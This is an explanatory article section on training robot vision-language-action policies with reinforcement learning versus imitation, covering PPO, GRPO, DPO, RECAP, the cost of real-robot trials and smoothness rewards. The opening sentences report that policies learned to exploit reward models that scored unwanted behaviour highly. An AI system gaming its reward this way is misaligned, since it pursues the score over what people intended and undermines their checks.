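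Early reward models scored some unwanted behaviour highly, and the policies learned to exploit this. Cabi and colleagues drew new curves for those runs and retrained, usually two or three times per task. In another experiment, the robot learned to plug in a USB key while a person corrected the reward model. It started with 100 demonstrations and exceeded an 80% success rate within eight hours, with about 65 extra curves. These trials show that human ratings can train a real robot, but they don't compare the results with an imitation-trained policy.

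### Imitation and PPO on the same task

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, made a direct comparison in simulation. OpenVLA controlled a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. Training used 16 objects and 16 table surfaces. The simulator gave 1 point for placing the object and 0.1 for grasping and holding it.

The demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. Its idle steps caused policies to get stuck, as the pauses in Cowling's recordings did, so Liu and colleagues removed about a third of the actions. They then trained policies on sets of a few hundred to 64,000 demonstrations. Success stopped rising at about 16,000 demonstrations, on both familiar and unseen scenes.

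Liu and colleagues gave OpenVLA a short warm-up on 140 demonstrations, then used PPO to train it by trial and error. On unseen objects and tables, it overtook the best imitation-trained policy after about 400,000 steps, not many more than the roughly 315,000 steps in 16,000 demonstrations, and ended 42.6% better. Liu and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable in the training setting, although in their full results PPO succeeded 94% of the time and imitation 78%.

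The imitation baseline could have been stronger. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, reran both methods and got a better imitation policy from 2,000 demonstrations and 7,500 training steps than the original had reached with 16,000 demonstrations and 60,000 steps. The plateau may therefore reflect training for too long as well as the limits of the demonstrations. The table shows average success in the training setting and in 15 changed settings:

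| Setting | Imitation, original | PPO, original | Imitation, rerun | PPO, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 78% | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| Changed appearance (tables, textures, image noise) | 64% | 77% | 74% | 76% |
| Changed meaning (objects, containers, wording) | 54% | 73% | 60% | 75% |
| Changed execution (positions, starting pose, moved object) | 40% | 78% | 46% | 82% |
| All changed settings | 55% | 75% | 62% | 77% |

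PPO did not make the policy notably more robust to changes in appearance. When the appearance changed, both policies' success fell by about 18% relative to the training setting in the original experiment, and the two performed almost equally well in the rerun. But the better baseline narrowed the gap in execution only slightly, from 38 points to 36.

In one execution test, the object jumped to a new place during the run. The PPO policy moved toward the new position, while the imitation policy continued its original movement. Liu and colleagues suggest that the planner's demonstrations never included such cases. PPO's own attempts covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles, and included failed grasps that it had to recover from.

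The experiment did not test DAgger or demonstrations with added noise, either of which could have taught an imitation policy some of the same recoveries. It therefore shows that trial and error beats copying a motion planner's clean runs, but not how much of the advantage comes from the score and how much from experience of going off course. Human demonstrations would also have been more varied than a planner's. Both papers tested a single kind of task in simulation.

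### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Liu and colleagues also tried DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method developed for language models. GRPO does without PPO's value function. In its basic form, it samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each one from its reward $R_i$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

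If two runs in a group of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every step in a run shares that advantage, so training penalizes a good grasp in a failed run as much as the slip that follows it, as with GRAPE's whole-run loss. With an accurate value function, training would penalize only the slip.

PPO did better than both GRPO and DPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's advantage estimates become unstable because each action changes the robot's situation. Starting all the runs in a group from the same state did not bring GRPO up to PPO's level. They suggest that DPO did worse because the rewards were too coarse to separate good runs from slightly better ones, and because the fixed dataset differed from the situations the policy met later. They used GRAPE's whole-run loss without its detailed scores, which put DPO at a disadvantage.

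In *TGRPO*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) modified GRPO by combining an advantage for the whole run with one for each step. They also had a language model write a reward function that gave points for stages such as approaching the object. On ten simulated tasks that involved putting an item in a basket, OpenVLA did better overall with this method than with PPO or imitation. However, the researchers had to tune the balance between the two advantages separately for each task. The best algorithm seems to depend on how detailed the reward is and how much tuning researchers do.

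### Using imitation to guide PPO

Imitation can also reduce the number of attempts that PPO needs. Poyarkov and colleagues tested three ways of combining the two. The first started PPO from the imitation-trained policy. The second added the imitation loss on the demonstrations to PPO's loss. The third penalised moving away from the imitation-trained policy, with the penalty falling to zero over the first 300,000 steps.

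| Training | Steps of practice | Training setting | All changed settings | Changed execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | none | 82% | 62% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% | 67% |
| PPO from the imitation policy | 1 million | 87% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO with imitation loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with fading penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% | 79% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% | 82% |

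With the fading penalty, PPO needed half as much practice to reach about the same level. Simply starting from the imitation policy worked much less well, and the trained policy kept most of the imitation policy's weakness in execution. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a policy that already fits the demonstrations closely is harder to change.

The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal. When the penalty was one sixth of its best value, success in changed settings fell to 52%, below PPO with no penalty. It is unclear why a weak penalty would do more harm than none. Some configurations ran only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

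### A score in the policy's input

On real robots, the company Physical Intelligence has used a method that keeps the imitation loss and puts the score in the policy's input. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call it RECAP. It suits policies that use flow matching, which have no exact action probabilities for PPO to raise or lower. Training goes as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an operator who takes over to correct mistakes. People judge several aspects of each run, which together determine whether it counts as a success.
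2. A value function learns to predict the outcome from any point in a run. Each step costs 1 and a failure costs a large penalty, so in a run that will succeed, the value is minus the number of steps left.
3. The change in this prediction over the next $N$ steps gives each action an advantage.
4. The policy imitates all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. The operator's corrections always count as positive.
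5. When the robot works on its own, its input always says "Advantage: positive".

With $r$ for the reward at each step and $V$ for the predicted value, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

The value function turns one label for the whole run into a score for each part of it. Suppose it predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is $-50-330+400=20$, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the cup slips and the prediction rises to 450 instead, the advantage is −100.

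The added words let the policy learn from bad actions without copying them. Suppose half the recorded grasps hold a cup by the handle and half by the rim, and that 80% of the handle grasps but only 20% of the rim grasps count as positive. A policy that simply imitated all the recordings would use the handle half the time, while a policy trained with the added words would use it 80% of the time when given "positive" in its input.

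Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. They compared it with a policy that had the same pre-training but then only imitated demonstrations of the task. RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

On T-shirts and shorts, the imitation policy already succeeded nearly every time. Two rounds of 300 runs, with no corrections from an operator, still raised successes per hour by 50%. Demonstrations alone do little to make a policy faster than the demonstrator, but this reward depends on how many steps the policy takes.

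The extra experience could explain part of the gain, so Amin and colleagues also used the same robot data for this task to train policies with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. Both barely improved on the starting policy. This suggests that RECAP's way of using the data matters, but the comparison was not entirely even. The regression policy lacked RECAP's pre-training, and PPO, which works best with data from the current policy, had to learn from recordings of earlier ones. In the FlowPRO trials, where every method used the same corrections, adding a good or bad label to the input beat the best version of DAgger by only about two points.

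### Cheap labels and expensive attempts

Robot tasks often have a simple test for success, such as whether a plug is in its socket, but no such test exists for a good summary. A simulator can test thousands of runs automatically, and a person watching a real robot can usually see the result at a glance. Testing success directly also leaves no reward model for the policy to exploit, although a badly chosen test can still reward the wrong thing.

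Each attempt requires time, equipment, energy and human effort for supervision and resets, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*. A failure may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Wear on the robot was one reason Cabi and colleagues trained from stored recordings.

The two million steps of PPO in simulation correspond to 25,000 runs of 80 steps. A real arm making six movements a second, as OpenVLA does, would need about 93 hours to complete them. If someone also needed 30 seconds to reset the table after each run, the resets would add 208 hours, whereas a language model can write 25,000 summaries with no physical resets.

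RECAP needs far fewer runs because it can reuse old data, but it still takes a lot of robot time. Each of the two rounds on box assembly used 600 runs by the robot alone and 360 with an operator's help. If every run lasted the ten minutes allowed in testing, one round would take 160 robot-hours. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

A world model, which predicts how a scene will change, can supply some of the feedback. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used one for reinforcement learning and tested the policy on four real tasks. Average success rose from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1% after reinforcement learning. The largest gain was on a task with a cup, from 33.3% to 83.3%. However, the starting policy was fairly weak, since π0.5 reached 61.4% without this reinforcement learning.

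Success labels also become less informative as the robot improves. Each label carries one bit of information when half the runs succeed, but only about 0.2 bits on average when 97% succeed, because nearly every label is then the same. People can still compare two successful runs and prefer the quicker or neater one.

### Smoothness, safety and style

Rewarding only success can make a robot move less smoothly. *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, on simulated tasks. OpenVLA's average jerk was 0.374 after imitation and 0.402 after reinforcement learning with a success reward. Near the object, the arm trained by reinforcement learning trembled and doubled back. The imitation policy had learned smooth movement from the demonstrations, but the success reward did nothing to preserve it.

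Fixing this did not require human judgement, because a program can calculate jerk from the robot's own movements. Li and colleagues changed the reward to

$$R=\text{success}\times(1-0.2\times\text{average jerk})$$

where success is 1 or 0. Two successful runs with average jerks of 0.3 and 0.5 now score 0.94 and 0.90, and a failure still scores 0. Under GRPO, a group of runs that all succeed would otherwise give the policy nothing to learn from. With the new reward, movement was 13.8% smoother than with ordinary reinforcement learning. On one set of tasks, average success under changed instructions, lighting, backgrounds and layouts also rose from 39% to 46%.

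Some qualities are better measured than judged by a person. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for large turning forces at the joints from their simulated robot tasks, because people watching a video cannot see those forces. Cabi and colleagues likewise warn that progress curves are hard to draw when speed matters or when a movement repeats, as in walking.

People must still decide what counts as success when no sensor measures it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may make all the right movements to wash a cup without getting it clean, so cleanliness needs a separate check. Amin and colleagues showed that stricter human standards can change a robot's behaviour. They counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up, and started each run from a position in which the imitation policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of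 600 runs, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the robot met the standard 97% of the time.

Safety is harder to include in a success label. A robot that delivers a glass gets the same score whether it carries the glass across the middle of the table or slides it along the edge. A person comparing the two runs would prefer the first. But to collect that comparison on a real robot, the robot has to slide a glass along the edge, which is a reason to gather such examples in simulation or with objects that don't break.
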